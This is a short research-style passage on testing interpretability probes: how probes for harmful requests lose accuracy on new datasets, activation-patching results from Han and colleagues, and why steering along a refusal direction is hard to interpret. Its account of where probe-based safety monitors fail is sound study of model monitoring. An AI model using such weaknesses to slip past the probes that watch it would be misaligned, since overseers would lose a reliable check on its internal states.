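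Data from a new domain can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to control for. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training set, but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Accuracy can also drop because of a misplaced threshold or because datasets define "harmful" differently, so researchers should also report AUROC. Success in a new domain is stronger evidence that the probe reads an internal state, unless both domains share the same shortcut.

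An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe detects. Han and colleagues replaced the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. The trace then named the second candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the activation came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, which fits the view that these activations determine the next word more than the decision. As with other patching experiments, replacing a whole activation can't show which part of it mattered.

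Changing activations only along the probe's direction is more specific, but a failure is hard to interpret. Han and colleagues first tested this at the point where the model writes its answer, where it should have worked. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion. A success would also be ambiguous, because a direction that makes a model refuse may represent a judgement that the request is harmful, or only the words that begin a refusal.
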